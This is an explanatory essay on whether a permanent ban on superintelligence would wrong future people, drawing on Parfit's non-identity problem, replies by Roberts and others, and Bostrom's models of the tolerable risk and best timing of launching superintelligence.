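# Forgoing Superintelligence and the Non-Identity Problem: Would a Permanent Ban Wrong Future People?

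## What would be given up, and what is the non-identity problem?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, and since 2025 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to ban it. They mainly fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might disempower or kill everyone. Most of them would lift the ban once certain conditions were met, whereas a permanent ban is one that its makers intend never to lift.

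A safe superintelligence might cure diseases, multiply wealth and lengthen lives, and a permanent ban would deny those benefits to every later generation. A ban would also change who is born, because people would meet, marry and conceive at different times with superintelligence than without it. Most people living under a long-standing ban would therefore never have existed if governments had allowed the technology. The non-identity problem is the question of whether a policy can wrong people who owe their existence to it, even when they seem to have a complaint about what it denied them. Its classic statement is Derek Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*.

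### Pauses, conditional bans and permanent bans

A pause stops development for a limited time, or until an institution such as a regulator is in place. A conditional ban lasts until a harder condition is met, such as agreement that the technology is safe, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. A permanent ban has no end date or condition for lifting it. A pause delays benefits, whereas a permanent ban means that any benefits only superintelligence could provide never arrive. A conditional ban could have either result, depending on whether its conditions are ever met.

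Most proposals in the current debate are not strictly permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text with comments from signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, sounds more absolute in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He wants to prevent superintelligence "outright", but he signed the same conditional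 statement and cites it in support.

Other proposals leave the end date open. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, asked for an indefinite cap on the computation that anyone may use to train a single neural network, and wrote of superhuman general-purpose AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, want a much broader ban. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's website, they propose outlawing the publication of better AI algorithms, because if algorithms became efficient enough to run on consumer hardware, any ban on superintelligence would need harsher enforcement and would fail sooner. A rule without an end date is not strictly a permanent ban, since most laws have no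 end date and their makers expect successors to revise them.

The clearest exception is a bill that US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. It would "permanently ban" the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would also pause other kinds of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. He also quotes an endorsement from Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Many supporters of a "permanent" ban may also have in mind a period much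 shorter than forever.

On 8 September, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. In a letter, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the letter, has drafted its own *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its purpose, to "achieve and maintain the effective prevention" of such systems in the United Kingdom, is also open-ended.

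Sanders and Casar were still pressing their bill at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their opponent in that exchange, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, favours legal speed limits on AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

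No legislature can bind its successors forever, so even the word "permanent" in a statute only expresses an intention. But that intention is what matters here. Later people seem to have the most to complain about under a ban meant to last forever, because the benefits of superintelligence would never come.

### How much would a ban forgo?

A ban's forgone benefits are the cures, wealth and added years of life that a safe superintelligence would have brought. Amodei, whose expectations are fairly typical of enthusiasts, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and create "a world of abundance". He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in calculations published in 2026, gives most weight to rejuvenation, meaning treatments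 that slow or reverse ageing. Some people who want a ban also accept that the benefits could be large. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the American bill, told its sponsors that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

Amodei sells AI, so his forecast deserves the same skepticism as any vendor's. A more interesting problem with using it against a ban is that he makes the prediction about AI without saying that the cures need superintelligence. If AI well short of superintelligence can cure most major diseases in a decade, a ban on superintelligence alone would deprive the sick of very little.

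Supporters of a ban give roughly that reply. Aguirre draws a line, which he calls the Gate, somewhat beyond the most capable systems of early 2024, and argues that systems short of it can give humanity nearly all the benefits it really wants. He adds that many of the supposed extra benefits beyond it are double-edged technologies that carry large risks of their own. Several signatories of the 2025 statement similarly favor building AI tools that help cure diseases, but not an autonomous system that is smarter than everyone. Casar has also said that his bill would not pause all AI, and he expects "medical breakthroughs" from the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

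The signatories assert this reply without arguing for it. Aguirre does argue for it, but he was writing when GPT-4 was the leading model and when, by his own account, AI could not outperform top human experts at their specialities. By November 2026, Amodei was writing that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". This progress partly helps Aguirre's case, since a ban that spares existing models would leave people with far better tools than he was counting on. But those tools lie beyond his Gate, and his cap on computation would probably have prevented them. If they turn out to matter a great deal for medicine, then the systems he thought sufficient in 2024 were not, and someone might reasonably suspect that the systems allowed under the next limit will also prove insufficient.

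The loss from a ban is the difference between how people would fare with a safe superintelligence and how they would fare with whatever AI the ban still permits. Suppose, with invented figures, that people would live 85 years on average with no further progress in AI, 110 with the AI that a ban allows, and 150 with superintelligence. The loss from the ban is then 40 years per person. Comparing 150 with 85 would overstate it as 65, because people would gain 25 of those years even under the ban.

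The gap can also change over time. Let *S(t)* be how well people alive at time *t* would fare with superintelligence, and *T(t)* how well they would fare without it. The loss at that time is *S(t)* − *T(t)*. If permitted tools and human scientists would eventually achieve everything superintelligence could, only more slowly, the gap closes. People who live and die during the delay then lose something, but anyone born afterwards loses nothing, even if the ban is permanent. If lesser systems could never provide some great goods, the gap stays open and every new generation loses. Nobody knows which of these is true, but the claim that future people have a serious grievance against a ban assumes that the gap stays open.

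The size of the loss also depends on how the ban is worded. The October 2025 statement concerns AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The American bill sets a lower bar. In their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that people could easily modify to do so. They would also ban systems with certain precursor traits, including the capacity to help design biological weapons. A system that can do that may well be able to design drugs too, so a ban this broad might outlaw some of the tools that were supposed to deliver the cures, which would increase the loss. The loss would be greater still under a ban on AI research like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want.

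For the philosophical problem it is enough that something valuable stays out of reach for good.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

People can harm someone who is not yet alive. Parfit imagines that he leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a century later it cuts a child. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt. So he has harmed the child, even though the child did not exist when he left the glass there.

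This case is simple because the child exists either way. Many choices also affect who exists. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm cell, and Parfit claims that if someone's parents had conceived a month earlier or later, that person would in fact never have existed and the parents would have had a different child. He thinks nearly every view of personal identity can accept this claim. An identity-affecting choice changes which particular people are later conceived. Parfit calls it a Same Number Choice if it leaves their number unchanged and a Different Number Choice if it changes their number.

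Parfit's best-known example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start that affects him all his life, though his life is still worth living, meaning good for him on the whole. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, with a better start. Most people think it would have been better if she had waited. Parfit shows that this can't be for the most obvious reason, that having the baby now is worse for her child, because this boy would never have existed if she had waited.

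The sentence "it would be better for her child if she waited" is true if "her child" means whichever child she ends up having. Parfit compares this to a general who always ends up on the winning side. If he wins his battles, he shows military skill. If he changes sides whenever he is about to lose, he still always ends up on the winning side, but this no longer shows any skill. Similarly, the sentence about the child is true on this reading, but it no longer describes anything bad happening to anyone.

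Parfit thinks we can defensibly either accept or deny that causing someone to exist can benefit him, and that neither answer helps the objector. If it can, the girl has benefited her son. If it cannot, she has still not made him worse off, because a life worth living is not worse for the person who has it than never existing.

In Parfit's second example, Depletion, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries and then, for many centuries, much lower than it would have been under conservation. The choice of policy affects whom people marry and when they conceive, so Parfit supposes that after a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. The people who inherit the depleted world therefore owe their existence to depletion. Because their lives are worth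 living, depletion is worse for no one who ever lives, even though it greatly lowers the quality of life for centuries.

What makes this a problem, as opposed to a curiosity, is that it sets several plausible claims against one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, *The Nonidentity Problem*, goes through the claims and the ways out. They come to this:

1. If we had chosen differently, the people whom our choice leaves badly off would never have existed.
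2. Those people have lives worth living, so our choice is not worse for them than the alternative.
3. Our choice makes nobody else worse off.
4. A choice is bad for a person only if it makes that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
5. A choice is wrong, or makes the future worse, only if it is bad for at least one person who does or will exist.
6. Our choice is wrong, or makes the future worse.

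The first four claims together imply that the choice is bad for nobody. Combined with the fifth, which philosophers call the person-affecting intuition, they imply that the choice is neither wrong nor a change for the worse. This contradicts the sixth claim, so at least one of the six must be rejected. A few philosophers reject the sixth and conclude that the girl and the depleting community did nothing wrong. Many more reject the person-affecting intuition and say that a future can be worse without being worse for anyone. Others keep that intuition but deny the fourth claim, holding that a choice can harm or wrong a person without leaving that person worse off. Others challenge the first claim, either by disputing what it takes for "a person" to be worse off or by arguing that the reasoning misuses probabilities. Some philosophers find the fault in the motives and attitudes of whoever made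 the choice, rather than in its effects.

Suppose that, instead of choosing Depletion, governments permanently ban superintelligence in 2027, that it would have been safe, and that it would have brought cures no other means can bring. In 2227 a woman dies at 80 of a cancer that superintelligence would have made curable. Her life was good on the whole. Without the ban, two centuries of history would have run differently and she would almost certainly never have existed, so the ban did not make her worse off. The same holds for nearly everyone else alive at the time. The first two claims therefore apply to a ban as well. The third does not, because a ban, unlike Depletion, makes identifiable living people worse off, such as a patient in 2027 who would otherwise have received the cure. The sixth claim is also far more open to question than in Parfit's cases, because supporters of a ban believe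 that building superintelligence might leave no future people at all. Only the supposition that it would have been safe removes that worry here. The non-identity problem thus affects the part of the case against a ban that appeals to the losses of people not yet conceived, but not the part that appeals to the losses of present people.

### Harming, wronging and making the future worse

Harming someone, wronging someone and making the future worse are different things, though people tend to conflate them in everyday speech. To harm someone, in the comparative sense that the fourth claim relies on, is to make that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been. To wrong someone is to act wrongly towards that particular person, who then has a complaint. A surgeon who cures a patient but operates without asking him has wronged him without harming him. A baker who opens a better shop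 across the street may harm the old baker, but this doesn't wrong her. An act can also make the future worse without harming or wronging any particular person. Parfit thinks this is true in the case of the 14-year-old girl. He says that if he were her actual child, he could accept that it would have been better if she had waited and had a different child, and that accepting this would not commit him to regretting his own life. The woman who dies in 2227 could take the same attitude to the ban.

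Future people, as the term is used here, are people not yet conceived who will exist if a given choice is made. Merely possible people would have existed under the choice not taken, and so never exist. If governments adopt a ban and keep it, nearly all the people who would have enjoyed the cures of the 23rd century are merely possible. The people who exist in their place lack the cures, but they would not have existed without the ban, so the loss may not be a loss to anyone in particular.

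Moral theories treat such a loss in different ways:

- On a narrow person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person, so in practice the view counts those who exist whatever we choose.
- On a wide person-affecting view, being brought into a good life also counts as a benefit to the person, so that one can compare the benefits that different people would receive.
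- On an impersonal view, outcomes rank by how well lives go in them, whoever lives those lives.

The girl's choice shows how these views differ. On a narrow view, there is no objection to her choice on the child's account. On a wide view, she has a reason to wait, because both possible children would benefit from existing but the later child would benefit more. On an impersonal view, she has a reason to wait because the outcome would contain a better life, regardless of whether existing benefits anyone. Parfit states an impersonal principle for Same Number Choices, in which the same number of people would ever live in either outcome. On this principle, an outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He says that this does not settle Different Number Choices. A ban on superintelligence is almost certainly a Different Number Choice, since much longer lives,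 much greater wealth and extinction would each change how many people are ever born.

The views also differ over how much danger is worth accepting. A theory's threshold risk is the probability of catastrophe below which, on that theory, building superintelligence is better than never building it. This threshold can vary widely between theories, even given the same facts about the technology. On a narrow view, the loss from extinction is the remaining lifetimes of people already alive. An impersonal view may also count every life that would have followed.

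## Whose existence would a permanent ban change?

The claim that most people under a long-standing ban would owe their existence to it assumes that parents who conceive at a different time have a different child, and that a ban would change when people conceive and with whom. Few philosophers dispute either assumption. How fast a ban would replace one set of future people with another is much less certain, and this matters a good deal for children born in the next few decades.

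### When is a later child a different child?

Parfit's Time-Dependence Claim holds that if a person had not been conceived when he was, he would never have existed. Parfit quotes a woman who wonders who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and says she overlooks the answer "No one".

Parfit then weakens the claim to make it uncontroversial. If his mother had conceived a few seconds earlier or later, the child would have grown from the same egg but almost certainly from a different sperm, and so would have had only some of Parfit's genes. People may disagree about whether that child would have been Parfit, so he relies only on the claim about conceiving at least a month earlier or later. The child would then have come from a different egg as well as a different sperm.

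One view that supports this is the Origin View, which holds that nobody could have grown from a different pair of cells than the pair he in fact grew from. In Parfit's example, if Immanuel Kant's parents had not conceived him in the month they did, no child would have grown from that egg and that sperm, so Kant would never have existed. Identical twins complicate the view, because two people then grow from one pair of cells, but the argument needs only the claim that Kant could not have come from another pair. The Time-Dependence Claim is more modest than the Origin View, because it is only about what would in fact have happened, not about what is possible.

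According to *The Nonidentity Problem*, the Stanford entry, some philosophers hold that a child from a different egg and sperm could still be the same child. Others think that claims about what would have happened to a person are really about a counterpart, whoever in the alternative history resembles that person in the relevant ways. On either view, a ban might leave later people worse off than they would otherwise have been. The entry's objection is that no one has to accept such a theory. Suppose your father had never met your mother and had his first child years earlier with someone else. A philosopher can construct a theory on which that child would have been you, but it is hard to see why you should believe it.

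### From a ban to a different conception

If a ban closes an engineer's laboratory, she might take a job in another city and marry someone she meets there. The man she would otherwise have married might marry someone else, or nobody. The couple who would have rented her new flat might live across town instead and have their first child a year later. None of the children born to these couples would have existed without the ban, and each would go on to affect other people's lives.

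Parfit also relies on changed marriages and changed timing when he estimates that, within a century or two of adopting a policy like Depletion, nobody alive would have existed without it. He writes that the proportion of later people who owe their existence to the policy grows "like ripples in a pool". He asks how many of his readers could truly claim they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

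His estimate of one or two centuries is for a choice that makes the standard of living slightly higher for a century. Superintelligence would presumably change much more, whether it went well or badly, so a ban would probably change who exists sooner than that.

Parfit's estimate may be far too slow, because he was counting changes of partner and delays of a month or more. On the Origin View, a different sperm is enough to make a different person, and a delay of seconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of someone who drives to the grocery store and slightly delays other motorists, some of whom conceive a child later that day at, say, 8:41 instead of 8:38. The essay responds to *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), in which MacAskill and Mogensen argue from the long-run effects of everyday actions that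 the usual moral constraints on doing harm would require people to do as little as possible.

Birth rates give a sense of how common such effects are. INED's *All countries*, a table of UN estimates from the French demographic institute, puts the world's population in 2026 at 8.30 billion, with 16.0 births a year for every 1,000 people. That is about 133 million births a year, or 364,000 a day. Each child has two parents, so on any day roughly one person in 11,400 conceives a child who will later be born. Anything that shifts the evening schedules of 11,400 people will therefore change about one conception on average.

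News of a worldwide ban on superintelligence would reach billions of people within about a day. Even a disturbance that began with one person could spread quickly. If each affected person changed the timing of one unaffected person's day, every day, the number affected would double daily and reach 8.3 billion in 33 days. The actual spread would be slower because disturbances overlap and some communities have little contact with the rest of the world. Still, someone who accepts the Origin View should expect complete replacement within years at most, and quite possibly within months.

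In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that any action with a significant effect on the future will very likely lead to a different set of people, because different sperm will fertilize different eggs. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, whose identity is already fixed.

The ban would start to change which children are conceived as soon as it affected anybody's behavior. If superintelligence would otherwise have been five years away, the children conceived in those years could already be different children, even though superintelligence would not yet have produced any cures.

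### Four groups of people

A ban sorts people into four groups:

- **People alive now.** They exist whatever governments decide. So do the children already in the womb when the ban begins, about 97 million of whom will be born if births continue at the present rate.
- **Shared future people.** Their parents conceive them after the ban begins, but so soon that its effects have not yet changed the conception. They too exist either way.
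- **People who exist only under the ban.** The woman who dies of cancer in 2227 is one of them.
- **Merely possible people.** They would have existed only if someone had built superintelligence.

On a narrow person-affecting view, only people alive now and future people who would exist with or without the ban count in practice. So it matters how many of those future people there are.

Suppose the ban begins at the start of 2027, births stay at 133 million a year, and the share of new conceptions common to both futures falls in a straight line from 100% to zero, over one year on a fast assumption or a hundred years on a slow one. Few people live much beyond 100, so on the slow assumption almost nobody alive in 2227 would exist in both futures, which fits the upper end of Parfit's estimate. On either assumption, the total number of future people common to both futures is the number of births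 per year multiplied by half the number of years the fall takes.

| Time since the ban began | Conceptions common to both futures (fast) | Conceptions common to both futures (slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 99.5% |
| 1 year | 0% | 99% |
| 25 years | 0% | 75% |
| 50 years | 0% | 50% |
| 100 years | 0% | 0% |
| **Total shared future people** | **66 million** | **6.6 billion** |

On the slow assumption, 64% of the children conceived between 2027 and 2100 would have existed without the ban, compared with less than 1% on the fast assumption. If the ban denied cures to those who would have existed anyway, it made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the non-identity problem does not arise for them. On both assumptions, the woman who dies at 80 in 2227 exists only under the ban, because her parents conceived her about 120 years after it began.

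Both rates are invented, but the fast one seems closer to the truth if the Origin View is right. Anyone who thinks a couple's child could have come from a different sperm and still been the same child should use a slower rate. Even then, a century looks too long, given how much superintelligence would change where people live, what work they do and how long they stay fertile.

### Same people, same number, different numbers

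Parfit distinguishes three kinds of choice. Same People Choices don't change who ever lives. Same Number Choices change who lives but not how many people do, and Different Number Choices change both. Burying the broken glass in the wood, as he describes it, is a Same People Choice. The 14-year-old girl's decision is a Same Number Choice if she will have one child either way.

If a trip to the grocery store can change who is born, hardly any choice is strictly a Same People Choice. Parfit answers that in most cases nobody can predict a choice's particular effects on who exists, or on how many people do, so people can ignore those effects and reason as if the same people would exist either way. This is sensible for grocery shopping, but not for a ban. Nobody can predict which individuals would exist under a ban, but if superintelligence would be safe and nothing else could match it, those individuals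 would predictably have shorter lives than the people who would have lived without the ban.

A ban would also almost certainly change how many people ever live. That total depends on births, and a person who lives for a thousand years counts only once, so longer lives change it only if they lead people to have more or fewer children. Longer lives do increase the number of people alive at any one time. Our World in Data gives 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025. If nobody had died, the world's population would have grown by 132 million instead of 69 million.

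Life-extending treatments developed with superintelligence might lead to far fewer births. In a population of constant size, the number of births each year equals the population divided by life expectancy. The UN expects the world's population to be about 10.2 billion in 2100, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. If it stayed there with a life expectancy of 80, there would be about 128 million births a year. If treatments instead kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years, as Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The same constant population would then need only about 7 million births a year. Over a thousand years, about 128 billion people would be born under the ban and about 7 billion without it.

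The population need not stay constant. People who remain fertile for centuries might have many more children, and in a 2003 paper Bostrom imagines 10 billion humans living around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies. Superintelligence might also kill everyone, which would end all births. The total number of people in any of these futures would almost certainly differ from the total under a ban. The choice of whether to ban superintelligence is therefore a Different Number Choice, which raises the further problem of how to weigh longer lives against more lives.

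### Does anyone really owe her existence to a ban?

The philosopher Melinda Roberts accepts that existence is precarious but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from this. In *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007), she argues that the reasoning behind cases like Depletion misuses probabilities. She develops the point in *Why Wear Blinders?* (2019) with a variant of another Parfit example.

In one thought experiment, a wealthy society is running out of fossil fuels. It chooses an energy source that raises its standard of living somewhat but produces toxic waste, which painlessly kills tens of thousands of people at the age of forty centuries later. Polly is one of them. If the society had chosen a safe source instead, she would never have existed, so the choice seems not to have harmed her. The philosopher David Boonin accepts this reasoning and concludes that such choices are permissible as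 long as they harm nobody else. He defended his position against Roberts and other critics in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (2019).

Roberts agrees that Polly would not have existed under the safe policy. But she points to a third possible history, in which the society chooses the safe policy, the same egg and sperm meet, and Polly lives past forty. No law of physics rules this out. Roberts thinks harm depends on what the society *could* have done for Polly, not just on what would have happened to her otherwise. She compares this to a doctor who gives a patient a drug that saves his life but leaves him badly impaired, when a second drug would have restored him to full health. Suppose the doctor would otherwise have walked out and let the patient die. The patient would then have been worse off without the first drug, but that is a poor defense of giving it instead of the second.

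To the objection that the third history is absurdly improbable, Roberts replies that Polly's existence was just as improbable under the risky policy. Just before the choice, either policy could have unfolded in countless ways, and Polly would have existed in almost none of them. People overlook this because they know that she exists. They compare her actual life under one policy with her tiny chance of a life under the other, which mixes hindsight with foresight. Roberts argues that mixing the two leads to contradiction. If a patient is unlikely to survive on either of two drugs, whichever drug he happens to survive on will look like the better one.

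The toxic waste would have been necessary for Polly's existence if it had worked like a fertility treatment, so that her cells could not have developed without it. But nothing in the example suggests this. Roberts concludes that the third history's improbability is no reason to ignore it, and that the risky policy can therefore harm Polly after all.

The same holds for the woman who dies in 2227. She would not have existed without the ban, but in 2027 her chance of ever existing was close to zero with or without it. The claim that the ban was a kind of gift to her in particular is therefore false, or at least unsupported. "She owes her existence to the ban" can easily suggest such a gift, but it is justified only as a statement that she would not have existed without the ban.

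Her chances of existing might not be equal under the two policies, though, because the number of births differs. With 128 million births a year under the ban and 7 million without it, any given possible person would be about 17 times more likely to exist under the ban, but her life would be about 17 times longer without it if she did exist. In a population of constant size, these effects cancel out exactly, so her expected years of life are the same under both policies. If superintelligence also brought a serious risk of extinction, the ban would be better for her in expectation. So even if Roberts's argument succeeds in Polly's case, it does not apply as straightforwardly to superintelligence as it does to energy policy.

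The main reply to Roberts, made by Greene (2016) in *Roberts on Depletion*, is that the harm she identifies is too small, by many orders of magnitude, to explain what seems wrong with Depletion. To illustrate with invented numbers, set aside the difference in births, and suppose that the woman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing under either policy and would have lived 40 years longer without the ban. Judged from 2027, the ban reduced her expected lifespan by a trillionth of 40 years, or about a thousandth of a second.

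Roberts could instead measure the harm against the best history that was physically possible for the woman, which makes the loss the full 40 years. But by that standard almost every choice harms almost everyone, because a person would nearly always have done better in some lucky sequence of events. Roberts can accept such a broad notion of harm, since she says that harming someone need not be wrong. But then finding that the ban harmed this woman gives her very little to complain about.

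## What would a ban cost people already alive?

The non-identity problem does not arise for people already alive when a ban begins. About 8.3 billion people could therefore complain that a ban leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence is the most detailed attempt to measure what people already alive would lose under a ban. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, as a narrow person-affecting view does in practice. He adopts this standpoint to see what follows from it, and leaves an impersonal analysis for future work. Some of his results are startling, but he writes that they do not on their own support any policy.

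### The surgery analogy and the 97% threshold

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics have. A patient with severe heart disease faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up so that he will probably die within months. A bypass operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many healthier years. Refusing to play Russian roulette would keep a person safe, but forgoing superintelligence would not, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

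In the simplest of Bostrom's models, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he gives the average living person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he gives them about 1,400 years, on the assumption that everyone keeps a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death, about 0.07% a year. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

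(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. That is the threshold risk on this model.

The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If quality stays the same, *q*₀ and *q*₁ cancel and the threshold is 97% again.

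The result depends less on the figure of 1,400 than one might expect. Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40. The threshold would then be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be about 67%. If expected years of life were all that mattered, even a fairly modest medical gain could therefore justify a risk that most people would call reckless.

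In the model, failure means that everyone dies. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, which would raise the tolerable probability of building such a system above 97%. But it might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which would lower that probability.

### When waiting is an option

The choice between now and never is the wrong one for most real decisions, because safety research might reduce the danger while people wait. Bostrom's timing model therefore asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today. Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and suppose this falls by a constant fraction *g* each year. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The average living person's expected years of life are then

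*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow if it does. The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative.

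Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a best delay of about 8.8 years, by which time the risk is 32%. A person's expected remaining life is 40 years if nobody ever launches, 700 if someone launches now, and about 774 if the launch comes after 8.8 years. On these numbers, the average living person would lose more than 700 expected years under a permanent ban compared with the best delay, but would be better off with a nine-year ban than with an immediate launch. The model is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban, but it can support a temporary one.

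Slow and fast safety progress both favor an earlier launch than moderate progress does. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the remaining risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. It is about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and less than two if it falls by 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves nothing, the best policy is never to launch.

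Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At that rate, about 207 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would die each year. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.75%. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 2.5% may be reasonable over a whole lifetime, but it is about three times too high for the first years of a delay. With 0.75% in the formula and safety progress of 5% a year, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 12%, instead of 32%.

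The assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate is also doubtful, and Bostrom drops it in a later model. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system and use it to help them. He expects these gains to shrink after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than set a fixed date.

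Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, doubts that waiting would help much. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that aircraft, cars and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. If AI works the same way, a halt would interrupt the process that makes it safe. This is reasonable for systems whose failures people survive, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. A ban on superintelligence alone would also still let developers learn from weaker systems.

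The central unknown is therefore how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) addresses this with an economic model that builds on Bostrom's and uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. A company can cut this to 8% by putting all its computing power into safety research before resuming development, but its customers then lose 13% of the value they would have got from its services over five years. The total delay is at most 12 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy can keep both the monthly risk and the delay within the model's limits. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity.

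Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might pause too early, drive research into secret programs, or build an oppressive system to enforce the rules. A temporary ban might also become permanent without anyone deciding it should. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and by then a new group will be in charge with its own reasons to wait.

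### Discounting, quality, risk aversion and priority

Few people value a year of life in the 13th century of their existence as much as next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate ρ, usually 3% a year, which reduces the value of later years simply because they are later. In his formulas this amounts to adding ρ to both death rates, so the threshold for launching now over never launching becomes

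*x* < 1 − *q*₀(*m*₁ + ρ)/(*q*₁(*m*₀ + ρ))

With a 3% discount rate and equal quality of life, the threshold falls from 97% to 44%, so the 97% figure depends heavily on giving full weight to years many centuries away.

A better life after the launch raises the threshold again. It also shortens the best delay, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, improving it further hardly changes the best delay, which then depends mainly on people's chance of living to see it. If life after the launch is much better than present life, discounting can even favor an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

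Bostrom also considers risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He models this with a utility function in which each additional year is worth less than the one before, and takes a moderate curvature (0.26) from studies in health economics.

The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The last two columns use the earlier example, in which the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year.

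| Assumptions, each added to those above | Threshold for launching now over never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Moderate risk aversion | 61% | 9 years | 31% |

The threshold depends a good deal on how people value their later years, though it is high in every row of the table. The table covers only temporary delays, not a permanent ban.

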